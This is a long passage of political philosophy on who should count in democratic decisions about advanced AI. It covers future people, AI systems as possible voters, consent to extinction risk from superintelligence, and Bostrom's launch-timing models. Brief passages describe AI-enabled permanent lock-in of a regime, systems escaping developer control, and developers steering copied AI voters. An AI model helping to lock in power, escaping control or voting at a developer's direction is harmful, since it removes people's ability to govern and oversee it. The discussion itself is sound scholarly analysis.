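Suppose the choice is between a future with ten billion excellent lives and one with eleven billion poor lives, lived by different people. If only people who will exist either way count as members, the present generation decides. If the people who will exist under the chosen option count, the rule gives no guidance, because a majority will turn out to have supported whichever option was chosen. Tännsjö describes representatives who ask their future constituents about the decision and report their approval, whatever was decided. If all possible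 people count, the rule gives a definite answer, but it favours the future with eleven billion poor lives.

In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius tries to improve on this by weighting the votes. He gives every possible future person a "guardian angel", an ideal proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person. The angels' votes depend on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it cannot, the angels of people who would exist under only one option have nothing at stake, so they abstain and the present generation usually gets its way.

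If existing can be better for someone than never existing, a possible person's stake is the well-being she would have if she existed. In the example, the ten billion have a combined stake of 800 billion units in careful development. Against it, the eleven billion have a combined stake of 55 billion and present people 80 billion, so careful development wins by 800 billion to 135 billion.

The winning margin of 665 billion units equals the difference in total well-being between the two futures, 1,280 billion if development is careful and 615 billion if it is fast. As with Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights for a fixed population, the option with the larger total always wins. Arrhenius shows that giving weighted votes to all possible people therefore makes democracy equivalent to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

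Under the same rule, fast development would win by 805 to 800 if it led to 145 billion lives at a level of 5 instead of eleven billion. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a big enough population with lives barely worth living beats a smaller one whose members all live very well. Arrhenius says one can take this as proof that representing possible people is absurd, or as a new reason to accept the conclusion. Tännsjö accepts the conclusion but still thinks such representation is too fanciful a model of democracy.

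The choice between these rules matters most when a decision could cause human extinction. If only people who will exist either way have a vote, the loss of future generations does not count, and a training run with a small chance of extinction endangers only people alive now. If all possible people count, the loss of those generations could outweigh everything else. If the people who actually come to exist count, extinction would leave no future people who could object to being ignored.

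### One vote for each future person

Even without questions about identity, if proxies cast one vote for each future person, they would soon outvote everyone else. Suppose the world's population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years on average, so that about 100 million people are born each year. Proxies for everyone born over the next 50 years would cast 5 billion votes, or 38 per cent of the total. If they represented the next 80 years of births, they would have half the votes. For a thousand years of births they would have 100 billion votes, about 93 per cent, and for ten thousand years more than 99 per cent.

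Nobody knows how many people will be born, and the decision itself may change the number. If proxies voted for future people in proportion to their number, whoever chose how far ahead to count would decide whether the proxies were a minority or could win every vote. The proxies would also be people alive today, with their own opinions about AI, religion and taxes. If they held a majority and agreed among themselves, a rule meant to protect future generations would put a small group of living people in charge.

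Giving future people a fixed share of seats avoids the need to count them. Tännsjö reports that Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving some seats in legislatures for representatives of posterity. If these representatives held ten seats in a parliament of 100 and all opposed a bill, it would need 51 of the other 90 votes, or about 57 per cent. That would make reckless laws harder to pass without letting the representatives govern. But ten is an arbitrary number, and Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold their representatives to account. Kavka and Warren compared the representatives to lawyers who look after the estates of the dead or the trusts of unborn descendants, but those lawyers usually follow instructions that somebody left.

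Bengtson contrasts future people with the dead, whom he thinks the all-affected principle would also include. A dead person may have written down what she wanted, so a trustee could vote accordingly, but future people have left no instructions. He suggests giving a third of a legislature's members the right to delay a bill or demand a referendum when it conflicts with dead people's interests, adapting a proposal Kristian Ekeli made on behalf of future people. These rights can delay a bill, but living voters would still decide the referendum.

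For AI, a veto limited to irreversible steps looks more promising. It could apply when a company wants to publish the weights of a dangerous model or a state wants to give an AI system powers that nobody could take back. It would not apply to a contained training run that engineers can stop and delete, though such a run may be dangerous in other ways. Somebody would have to decide what counts as irreversible, and delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model could help doctors cure a fatal disease, blocking it for five years would lead to preventable deaths.

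A trustee for future people would have a simpler task if she were told only to protect their ability to choose for themselves, because she would not have to guess what they will value. She would still face hard cases, but she would not need an opinion about the best diet or religion for people in 2300.

### Lock-in

Rulers have often tried to make their values or institutions permanent, and have mostly failed. They died, their heirs wanted different things, their soldiers refused to shoot, and officials gradually forgot or reinterpreted what the rulers had intended.

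Advanced AI could remove several of these obstacles. Engineers can copy a system's aims exactly, so its replacement in five hundred years could have the same aims. Copies stored in different places could restore a system that had failed or been altered. A ruler whose police and soldiers were machines would need fewer people who might refuse an order, and the machines could detect opposition before it became organized. This is far from certain to work, because rivals, accidents or copying faults could still break such a regime. But even a modest chance of success matters a great deal if the regime could last for centuries.

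Lock-in also shows where Tännsjö's argument is weakest. People living under a locked-in regime would owe their existence to the decision that created it, so by his reasoning the decision would not have made them worse off. But they would have to obey the regime, and unlike people who inherit an ordinary law, they could not repeal it. Their complaint is about being subject to the regime, and it does not depend on whether they would otherwise have existed.

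*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* argues that lock-in would be undemocratic because democracy involves taking turns at governing and being governed. Someone who accepts that arrangement has agreed in principle that others will govern after her, including people who do not exist yet. A majority that used AI to make its own policies permanent would take its turn at governing but deny later people theirs.

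One view is that future people do not need a vote now as long as they will have a real chance to decide later. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes taking part in decisions about laws and policy from having the power to determine the rules of the political framework. He doubts that legitimacy always requires including future generations in today's decisions. One could agree with him about ordinary laws and still insist that each generation should be able to change the framework it inherits.

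Not every lasting rule takes away later people's power to decide for themselves. A constitution that guarantees free elections binds them, but they can still revise other things. Difficult cases arise when the present generation is sure that a value is right. Someone might want AI systems to enforce a ban on slavery for ever, and few people would object to the ban itself. But earlier generations were just as sure about many things that their descendants now find appalling, and a mechanism that makes a good value permanent would do the same for a bad one. It seems better to let later people decide whether to keep the ban, even at some risk that they will drop it.

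### How bodies for future generations have fared

Several governments have created bodies to speak for future generations, but none of these bodies has had anything like a vote in proportion to the number of people it speaks for. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. According to the environmental website Resilience, its 17 members work on long-term scenarios for technology and other matters. The members are elected politicians who answer to present voters.

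Israel gave its representative for future generations more power. In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills, and his right to reasonable time to prepare comments let him slow legislation in practice. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later abolished the post.

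Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints about environmental damage, commented on draft laws and could intervene in court cases. Under the new constitution that took effect in 2012, his separate office became a deputy's post with weaker powers within the office of a general commissioner for human rights.

The Welsh commissioner's office has lasted longer. Under a 2015 law, the commissioner advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. They have to follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway relief road near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019. It cited the cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much difference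 she made.

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations along with a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. They promised to take the interests of future people into account, but the declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody a vote or a veto on behalf of those people.

The bodies that could obstruct governments, in Israel and Hungary, disappeared or lost their independence within a few years, while the advisory ones in Finland and Wales survived. Four cases do not prove a rule, and Hungary's government was rebuilding many institutions at the time, but the pattern points to a weakness in any trustee for future people. The living create the post, choose who fills it and can abolish it, and they are most likely to abolish it when the trustee tries to stop something they want. A veto over the release of a powerful AI system would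 meet much stronger opposition than a delay to an ordinary bill. It would probably need protection in a constitution or a treaty, which would itself bind later voters.

### Whether an AI system could belong to the demos

AI systems may one day have to live with these decisions too. In another chapter of Bowman's collection, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg ask whether such systems could ever qualify as members. They ask which properties a member needs, and set aside the answer that only humans can belong, partly because some democratic associations already have cities or companies as members.

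To have a claim to a vote, an entity needs more than to be affected by a decision or subjected to it. A chess program has a goal, and a law that restricts its use affects its ability to reach that goal. If any goal counted as an interest, the program would have a claim to a vote, and so would a virus. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore say that the all-affected principle needs a condition of patiency, meaning that the entity's interests matter for its own sake. They reject a version that requires the capacity for autonomy, because it would imply that the interests of young children and of some people with intellectual disabilities deserve no political consideration. They prefer a version that requires consciousness, the capacity to experience things such as pleasure and pain.

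In 2022, they assumed that existing AI was not conscious and that a future conscious system would qualify as a member. That condition is clear, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. A system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, so its own testimony would be weak evidence.

The all-subjected principle instead requires some form of agency, the ability to act in the relevant way. The weakest version requires only legal personality, the status of having rights or duties in law, which legislatures and courts can confer on almost anything. Rivers in India and New Zealand have received it, and in 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to create an "electronic personality" for sophisticated AI. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that on this version AI could already qualify if the law recognized it as a legal person. But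 membership would then depend on whoever writes the law, and an existing electorate could add voters by statute. This brings back the boundary problem, because someone has to decide who may enlarge the demos.

A stronger version requires the ability to comply with the law. A river cannot do this, and in 2022 it also looked difficult for AI. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite a study which found that the vague and conflicting rules of Dutch traffic law were a serious obstacle for self-driving cars. They expected more advanced systems to overcome such problems, and language models have since become much better at interpreting legal texts, though a system that interprets a rule well may still not follow it.

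The most demanding version requires the ability to recognize the law's authority as legitimate. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg compare obeying the law with not jumping off tall buildings. An observer would see a regular pattern in both cases, but people avoid jumping because it would kill them, whereas they may obey a law because it is the law. An AI system that kept to the speed limit only because its training penalized speeding would be like the person who avoids jumping. To qualify, it would have to judge whether the law's authority deserved obedience, which requires moral concepts. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg are uncertain whether any AI will ever do this.

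A machine might meet only one of the two conditions. A conscious machine might suffer from a decision without being able to understand it, as an infant or an animal can. It could be a candidate for representation by a trustee, but it would have no use for a vote. Another machine might understand the law and reason well about its legitimacy without feeling anything. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg suggest that the reasons behind each principle could support requiring both properties, since influence is useful only to agents and freedom matters only to beings whose interests count.

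### Votes for systems that can be copied

Even an AI system that met every condition would pose a problem that human voters do not, because it could be copied. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and gives each qualifying AI system one vote. A company could outvote the entire population by running 10 million and one copies of its system. If running a copy on election day cost a dollar, this would cost about $10 million, far less than a serious US presidential candidate spends on a campaign.

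If each AI system had a vote, a company could gain votes by copying its systems. Counting identical copies as one voter would not prevent this, since the company could make each copy slightly different. Counting systems by the company that made them would give votes to companies. Weighting votes by stakes would not help if every copy were conscious and had something to lose, because each new copy would add its own stake to the total. The company could then win a weighted vote by making more copies, just as a government could win one by promising to bring more people into existence.

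A waiting period before AI systems could vote would make it harder to create many new voters quickly. Human children wait 18 years in most countries, and immigrants often wait several years for citizenship. But a company could create the systems years in advance, and a long wait would be unfair to a system that qualified. Giving all AI systems together a fixed share of the vote would remove the incentive to make copies, just as a fixed share for future people would remove the need to count them. It would leave open how large the share should be and how the systems should divide it.

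None of these rules addresses a developer's influence on how its AI systems vote. Parents shape their children's opinions, but they cannot set them precisely or produce a million children who agree on every ballot. A developer might be able to do something close to that. Unless outsiders could establish that a system was able to disagree with its developer, giving the system a vote could mean giving the developer an extra one.

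## The view that no vote can license the risk

Some people think that no majority vote could permit building superintelligence, even if the electorate included proxies for future people. They believe that building AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task would expose everyone to a serious chance of death, and that nobody may do this to people who have not agreed to it. On this view, neither a majority of Americans nor a majority of everyone alive could permit it.

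### Who holds the view

Many people complain that AI companies never obtained the public's consent, but they mean different things. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, says that six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quotes him and calls for a referendum, although the columnist admits he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask. A referendum would satisfy someone whose complaint is that the companies never asked, but not someone who objects that people who voted no would face the danger anyway.

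Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports a stronger claim by prominent researchers, that building superintelligence without humanity-wide consent is an "impermissible imposition". Such consent could mean a worldwide majority or the agreement of every person, and only the stricter reading rules out deciding by majority vote.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short appeal published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the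 former Irish president Mary Robinson and the American nationalist Steve Bannon.

The Statement does not say which public has to agree. It might be the American public, whose government could stop the American companies, or the public of every country, or a worldwide majority. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Aguirre as saying that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that "We did", but the institute had polled only Americans.

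Because the Statement requires both conditions, public support alone could not lift the ban. In effect, voters may approve only a safe system. This is milder than requiring everyone's agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, and it leaves open another question of membership, which is which scientists count towards the consensus. Counting only those who work on the most advanced systems would produce a group made up largely of company employees, while counting all scientists would include many who have never studied AI.

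The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, though they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Their case hardly depends on consent, because nobody would have a good reason to agree to near-certain death. Consent matters more when the risk is 1 or 10 per cent, because some people might accept that risk while others refuse it.

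### How large the risk might be

Some of the people building advanced AI say that the risk is substantial. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* reports this as the chance that the technology kills everyone, which is a narrower outcome. It also reports that Elon Musk puts the chance of everyone's death at 20 per cent, a figure he gave in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said only that the risk is above zero and probably not negligible.

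In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. AI has improved a great deal in the three years since. The respondents' estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* compares AI companies to a chemist working in one's apartment building, and argues that people can object without believing that AGI will kill everyone. If the chemist himself says that his work might kill the residents, they have good reason to make him stop until somebody has checked. A critic could reply that developers exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls such warnings "politics masked as predictions". If an inspector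 found that the chemist was boasting, the residents would lose their reason to stop him. The comparison therefore supports an inspection and a pause more clearly than a permanent ban.

### The argument from consent

The argument has five steps.

1. Building superintelligence would expose every person alive to a substantial chance of death.
2. Nobody may expose a person to a substantial chance of death without her consent.
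3. A vote does not give the consent of people who voted against the proposal or could not vote.
4. Some people would vote against building superintelligence, and some could not vote.
5. So no vote would make it permissible to build superintelligence.

The word "substantial" is necessary, because every driver and every airline exposes strangers to a tiny chance of death. But it requires choosing a threshold, which is also a problem for the all-affected principle. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is surely above any sensible threshold, since the expected toll is 80 million deaths. A chance of one in a billion is probably below it, but nobody has shown that the risk from any particular system is that small.

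Using a chatbot to write a shopping list does not amount to accepting a chance of death from a different and much more powerful system. Some people think the public has already consented by using AI products such as ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But many people use these products because they fear falling behind at work.

Governments sometimes expose people to a serious chance of death without their consent. A democracy at war can conscript a man who voted against the government, and his chance of dying may be well above 1 per cent. If conscription can be legitimate, a majority may sometimes impose such a risk. Defenders of the argument can reply that conscription needs a special justification, such as an invasion that already threatens everyone, and that few people would accept conscription for a war to make the country richer. A company that wants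 to build superintelligence for profit would find it hard to pass the same test. A government that wants to cure diseases that would otherwise kill most of its citizens might find it easier.

### A veto for eight billion people

If consent means that every person must agree, requiring it would amount to a permanent ban. Each of about eight billion people would have a veto, and even if only one in a million refused, there would be about 8,000 refusals. About two billion people are also under 15, too young to consent for themselves.

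Giving everyone a veto over building superintelligence also favours those who oppose it, because one refusal is enough to stop it. A woman with a fatal illness that AI might cure could object that she never agreed to stopping development either. If the rule were that development goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it, she could veto the ban. The result of a unanimity rule therefore depends on what happens by default when people disagree, and someone has to choose that default first.

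The best reason to give more weight to people's refusal of a risk than to their refusal of caution is that causing someone's death is usually worse than failing to prevent it. A sick woman may take an untested drug herself, but she may not put it in the town's water supply to get the dose she needs. Everyone else may refuse to be exposed to the drug, and her refusal to go without it would not give her the right to endanger them.

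This reasoning is weaker when people cannot go separate ways. Suppose a ship is sinking. If it stays on course, everyone will drown within two days. If it turns towards the coast, there is a 10 per cent chance that it hits rocks and sinks at once, but otherwise everyone will survive. Nobody can get off, so the captain has to choose for all of them. It would be absurd to let one passenger forbid the turn, but a vote would be a reasonable way to decide.

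For some people, the world as it is resembles the sinking ship. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, the expected deaths from a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone equal 15 or 16 months of ordinary deaths. But a healthy child can expect to live for decades even if nobody ever builds superintelligence, so she has much less reason to accept the risk.

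### The trade for one person

Let L be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and M the number she can expect if someone builds it successfully. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone immediately. If she cares only about her expected number of years, she should accept the risk when

(1 − p) × M > L, which means p < 1 − L/M.

Bostrom uses 40 years for L, roughly the world average. For M he assumes that medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, for the rest of their lives. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. Immediate launch then gives more expected years of life than no launch at all as long as p is below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to the average 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

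The table shows the limits for the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old from the earlier example, who have 60 and 10 years left without superintelligence.

| What success would give each person | Highest risk a 20-year-old should accept | Highest risk an 80-year-old should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Six more months | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 20 more years | 25% | 67% |
| 1,400 years in total | 95.7% | 99.3% |

The older person can accept more risk in every row because she has fewer years to lose. If success meant 20 more years and the risk were 50 per cent, the 80-year-old should favour a launch and the 20-year-old should oppose it. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

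The limits also depend on who would receive the medicine. A 20-year-old who would never get it has an M of 60, the same as her L, so her limit is zero. If she had a 10 per cent chance of getting 20 more years, her M would be 62 and her limit about 3 per cent. The figure of 97 per cent assumes that everybody benefits, which is far from certain if a few companies own the technology.

### Launching now or later

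People can also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. The cost is that some of them die in the meantime from causes that superintelligence might have prevented. Bostrom's basic model of this choice assumes that a person faces a yearly death rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and that the risk of catastrophe falls at a steady rate r. Under these assumptions she does best to wait until the risk has fallen to

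p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and to launch at once if it is already lower.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research cuts what remains by a tenth each year, so that r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years, m₀ is 0.025 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, after a little over nine years. With yearly death rates that match 60 and 10 remaining years, the 20-year-old should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent, after almost 13 years, and the 80-year-old should launch at 48 per cent, after about four months. A constant yearly chance of dying is unrealistic, since the chance rises with age, but the example shows how far apart the two people's interests could be.

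Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a superintelligent system that they can study but have not yet deployed. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years. He adds that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful countries, or require enforcement that moves the world towards totalitarianism. He does not claim that his models settle what governments should do.

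### What the sum leaves out

Few people care only about their expected number of years. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, although it leaves their expected years unchanged. He therefore makes each extra year count for somewhat less than the last. With a typical figure from health economics, the value of a life grows as the number of years to the power of 0.74. In the table above, this reduces the 20-year-old's limit from 25 to about 19 per cent when success adds 20 years, and from 96 to about 90 per cent when it leads to 1,400. So this kind of caution makes little difference if the potential gain is enormous.

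The sum also treats everyone dying together as no worse than the same number of people dying separately. If a treatment kills 1 per cent of the people who take it, the survivors can still raise children and carry on what the dead had begun, but a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to do so. A person who cares about her grandchildren, or about there being any people in the future, would therefore accept less risk than the table suggests. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only the interests of existing people, though he thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view.

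The choice of who decides can widen this gap. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a larger risk. An elderly president or company founder might therefore be a poor judge of the risk for everybody else, even without a financial interest in the result.

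Under the formula, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, should accept a very high risk in return for another 1,400 years. In *Full speed ahead* he rejects Bostrom's argument for speed as abhorrent in the present circumstances. A defender of the formula could reply that Häggström doubts its assumptions about what superintelligence would achieve. But he might accept those assumptions and still refuse the risk, and the formula cannot show that he would be wrong.

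Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The comparison works well as an account of what might be good for a patient, but it also counts against building superintelligence without consent, because surgeons need a competent patient's permission even for an operation that would add years to her life. Building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, including those who had refused.

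### A share of the gains

If people cannot all consent, developers could at least compensate them for the danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose that everyone alive when superintelligence arrives should get some share of the benefits, as compensation for the risk they faced. This is simpler than a worldwide vote because it requires a way to pay people but not an agreed electorate. It would also make the assumption that everyone gains from success more realistic.

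The compensation might have to be very large. In the earlier invented example of a training run, the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe costs each person 100,000 dollars on average, or 800 trillion dollars for the whole world, which is more than six years of current world output. The run's gains, minus the losses of people whose work disappears, are only 4 trillion dollars, or 500 dollars each. Even if the risk were 1 in 10,000, fair compensation would be 1,000 dollars each, twice the gain per person. An ordinary commercial success could not produce enough to compensate everyone, though a system that cured ageing could.

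The developers could not pay anyone after a catastrophe. They could pay in advance, or put shares in the company into a trust for everyone in the world before training begins. Otherwise people would have to rely on the company's promise to pay, and by the time payment was due the company might be too powerful for any court to enforce that promise.

Compensation does not replace consent, either. When a government takes a farm to build a railway and pays a fair price, many people think it has treated the owner acceptably even if she refused to sell. Most would object much more strongly if it exposed her to a 1 per cent chance of death and paid her for the risk. Miners and test pilots accept extra pay for dangerous work, but they can turn the job down. Fair payment would make imposing the risk less unjust and could persuade more people to agree, but some would still refuse.

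### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

Governments have faced a similar problem before. According to Wisdom of Crowds' *The Hard Problem of Technology*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his superior, Arthur Compton, reportedly discussed in 1942 whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and oceans. Physicists on the bomb project calculated that it would not. Because the project was secret, nobody outside it could object or check their work.

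Later tests harmed people far away. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, writes that the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The Marshall Islanders lived under American administration but could not vote in American elections. In the 1980s the United States agreed to put 150 million dollars into a fund for them. A tribunal then awarded them more than 2 billion dollars, most of which they have never received. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes that developers will compensate the people they put at risk.

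In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing country's territory. So the three governments accepted limits on endangering other countries without a worldwide vote. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

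Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over France's nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia argued that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and its right to decide whether its people would face radiation. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the cases continued. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and kept testing. It later announced that it would move its tests underground, and in December 1974 the court decided by nine votes to six that there was no longer a dispute to settle. The court never ruled on whether a country may expose others to such a danger without their consent.

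Australia claimed the right to refuse on behalf of all Australians. If decisions about AI followed the same model, about 200 governments would hold vetoes instead of eight billion individuals, and a government could consent for citizens who disagreed. A treaty on AI could also copy the rule on underground nuclear tests by allowing dangerous training runs only where developers could show that the danger would stay inside the country. Nobody yet knows how to show that for a system that might escape its developers' control.

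## Whether being affected gives a claim to a vote or only to be considered

When Australia took France to court over French nuclear tests, it claimed the right to refuse the fallout. It could have made the weaker claim that France had to consider Australians' health before deciding whether to test. Both claims rest on the fact that the tests affected Australians, but the weaker one leaves the decision with France.

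People often misread writing about AI, taking a claim to be considered for a claim to a vote, or the reverse. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes a statement that urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it "benefits society". The writer objects that the statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary and not as a participant. The signatories wanted the public's interests to count, while their critic wants the public to take part. Political theorists divide in much the same way. Goodin and Arrhenius favor a vote, and Miller favors consideration.

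### Who decides, how, and what

Laura Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide? Beyond the Democratic Boundary Problem*, argues that the debate conflates the separate questions of who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what the right answer is. For example, if Marc wants to give money to charity, he should be the one to choose the charity, because the money is his. He should compare how important the charities' goals are and how well they pursue them. Several charities would be good choices, but a corrupt one would not.

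The reason for letting someone decide varies by case. In Marc's case it is autonomy. A university lets the teacher of a course set the exam because this usually produces the fairest and best-designed exams. When a department hires a lecturer, several arrangements seem acceptable, such as a vote of all its members, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts. A vote of the whole department gives more people a sense that the new colleague is their choice, but it may end in deadlock if the department is large and divided.

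A hiring decision affects the candidates more than almost anyone, yet nobody wants them on the panel. Similarly, in Nozick's example, the suitors a woman rejects have no vote on whom she marries. Valentini concludes that the all-affected principle is a better guide to how people should decide than to who should decide. The woman should be sensitive to the feelings of the men she turns down. Even this guidance has exceptions, since a hiring panel owes candidates fair and professional treatment but should not give the job to whoever needs it most.

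Valentini has a similar complaint about the all-subjected principle. Someone who calls the police to keep an intruder out of her flat is using coercion but does not owe the intruder a say. Pupils have to obey a teacher without helping to set the rules. Having a say may also not be enough to create a duty to comply. Suppose a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets, and a resident who has no interest in it does not vote. Valentini thinks that the chance to vote does not oblige him to pay. If that is right, including everyone in a worldwide ballot on a training run would not by itself oblige the losers to accept the result.

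### Choosing within limits

Supporters of the all-affected principle usually reply that individual rights, such as the woman's right to choose her husband, come first, and that the principle applies to the decisions that remain. Joseph Carens (2024) takes a similar position in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*. He thinks the principle works best when it is already fairly clear which options are morally permissible and the open question is who may choose among them. For example, migrants might agree to give up basic rights for a better chance of admission to a rich country. Carens does not think their agreement would make the arrangement acceptable, because "desperate people will agree to almost anything".

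Carens also notices that when Nozick published his example in the 1970s, the law allowed the woman to marry only a man. Other people had already removed some of her options, partly by democratic means, before she made her supposedly private choice. So a person can have the only say in a decision and still control little, because others decided what she could choose from.

Valentini does not think limiting the principle solves its problems. Once everyone agrees that the candidates should not vote on the job, the principle seems to favour a vote of the whole department, since all its members will work with the new lecturer. But a small committee may be just as good, and the principle cannot easily explain why. She thinks that when the principle gives the right answer, it only happens to match the answer that other values support.

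Bengtson and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen go further and claim that nothing explains why being affected should give someone a right to take part. The obvious candidates for an explanation are Fung's two reasons, that people without influence may see their interests ignored and that influence is part of running one's own life. The first supports a vote only where nothing else, such as a court or a treaty, would protect people equally well. The second is hard to apply to large electorates, where one vote controls almost nothing. Valentini adds that it is unclear how taking part preserves the autonomy of people who lose a vote. She thinks it is more likely to convey that they have equal status and to give them a sense that the decision is partly theirs.

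These reasons do not establish a general right to a vote, but each can support one in particular circumstances. A defender of the all-affected principle might say that a sensible version of it needs no more than this.

### Democracy as one arrangement among several

Whelan thought democracy was a method that could not be used to choose its own members, and Arrhenius replied that the democratic ideal contains a rule of membership. Valentini denies that there is a single democratic ideal. She uses "democracy" for a family of institutions with universal suffrage, free and fair elections and broadly majoritarian voting. In the right circumstances these institutions express equality, keep the peace and protect basic rights, but introducing them too early in an unstable country whose people do not trust one another could damage all three. So she would ask which distribution of power the circumstances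 justify, and she expects the answer to be democratic only in some cases.

Valentini tests the rival principles on her own experience. She is an Italian citizen who lived in Britain until December 2020. In 2016 she could vote neither in the referendum on leaving the European Union nor in the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, because she could escape Brexit by moving to another European country, as she later did, but nobody could escape the effects of an American president's policies on war and the climate. Yet her exclusion from the Brexit vote troubled her much more.

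The all-affected principle predicts the opposite. Subjection does not explain the difference well either. British law makes theft in Britain punishable for anyone, and American law does the same for theft in the United States, so both apply to her wherever she lives. She felt more attached to Britain, but she never minded having no vote in British general elections.

Valentini thinks two other things explain her reaction. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, but the existing system of states could not accommodate an American election open to everyone affected. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship guaranteed her rights there, and the referendum let other people change those terms without her. She admits this point is debatable, since every member state always had the right to leave.

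One person's feelings about two votes are weak evidence, and someone from the Marshall Islands may feel quite differently about American elections. But the example shows a kind of complaint that counting stakes would miss. An illustrator who put her drawings online years before any company trained an image model on them could object that companies changed the terms on which she had shared her work, even if the change cost her little money. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly gives people's production of data as one of four grounds for communities to take part in shaping AI, alongside democratic legitimacy, social justice and control over one's own knowledge.

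### What a group may do to outsiders

Ben Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, shifts the question from who decides to what anyone may permissibly do. He argues that democratic procedures are for agents acting together, so only agents can have votes, although many beings with interests are not agents. In his view, any group may regulate its own affairs for its members' benefit, just as a person may run her own life, but neither may injure others. It does not matter, from a democratic point of view, how the group came to have its particular members. The group needs to widen the franchise only if it cannot avoid injuring outsiders.

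In Arrhenius's case of the nuclear test beside the Mexican border, this rule forbids the Americans to send fallout into Mexico. They do not have to give Mexicans a vote, because they can cancel the test. Likewise, a company must not carry out a training run with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if it can refrain. This agrees with the argument that nobody may impose such a risk without consent, but Saunders's rule leaves room for a vote in cases like the sinking ship, where every course endangers somebody.

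Whether outsiders have a claim to a vote therefore depends largely on whether the danger from AI is avoidable. If a company can stop without injuring anyone, outsiders have a claim that it stop but no claim to a vote. On the ordinary view, stopping does not injure sick people who lose the chance of a cure, though it leaves them worse off than they might have been. If a rival would build the same system anyway, stopping might still leave people exposed to the danger, which again supports a wider franchise. Awkwardly, companies could make the danger unavoidable by racing each other, and other people would then have one vote among billions instead of a right to be left alone.

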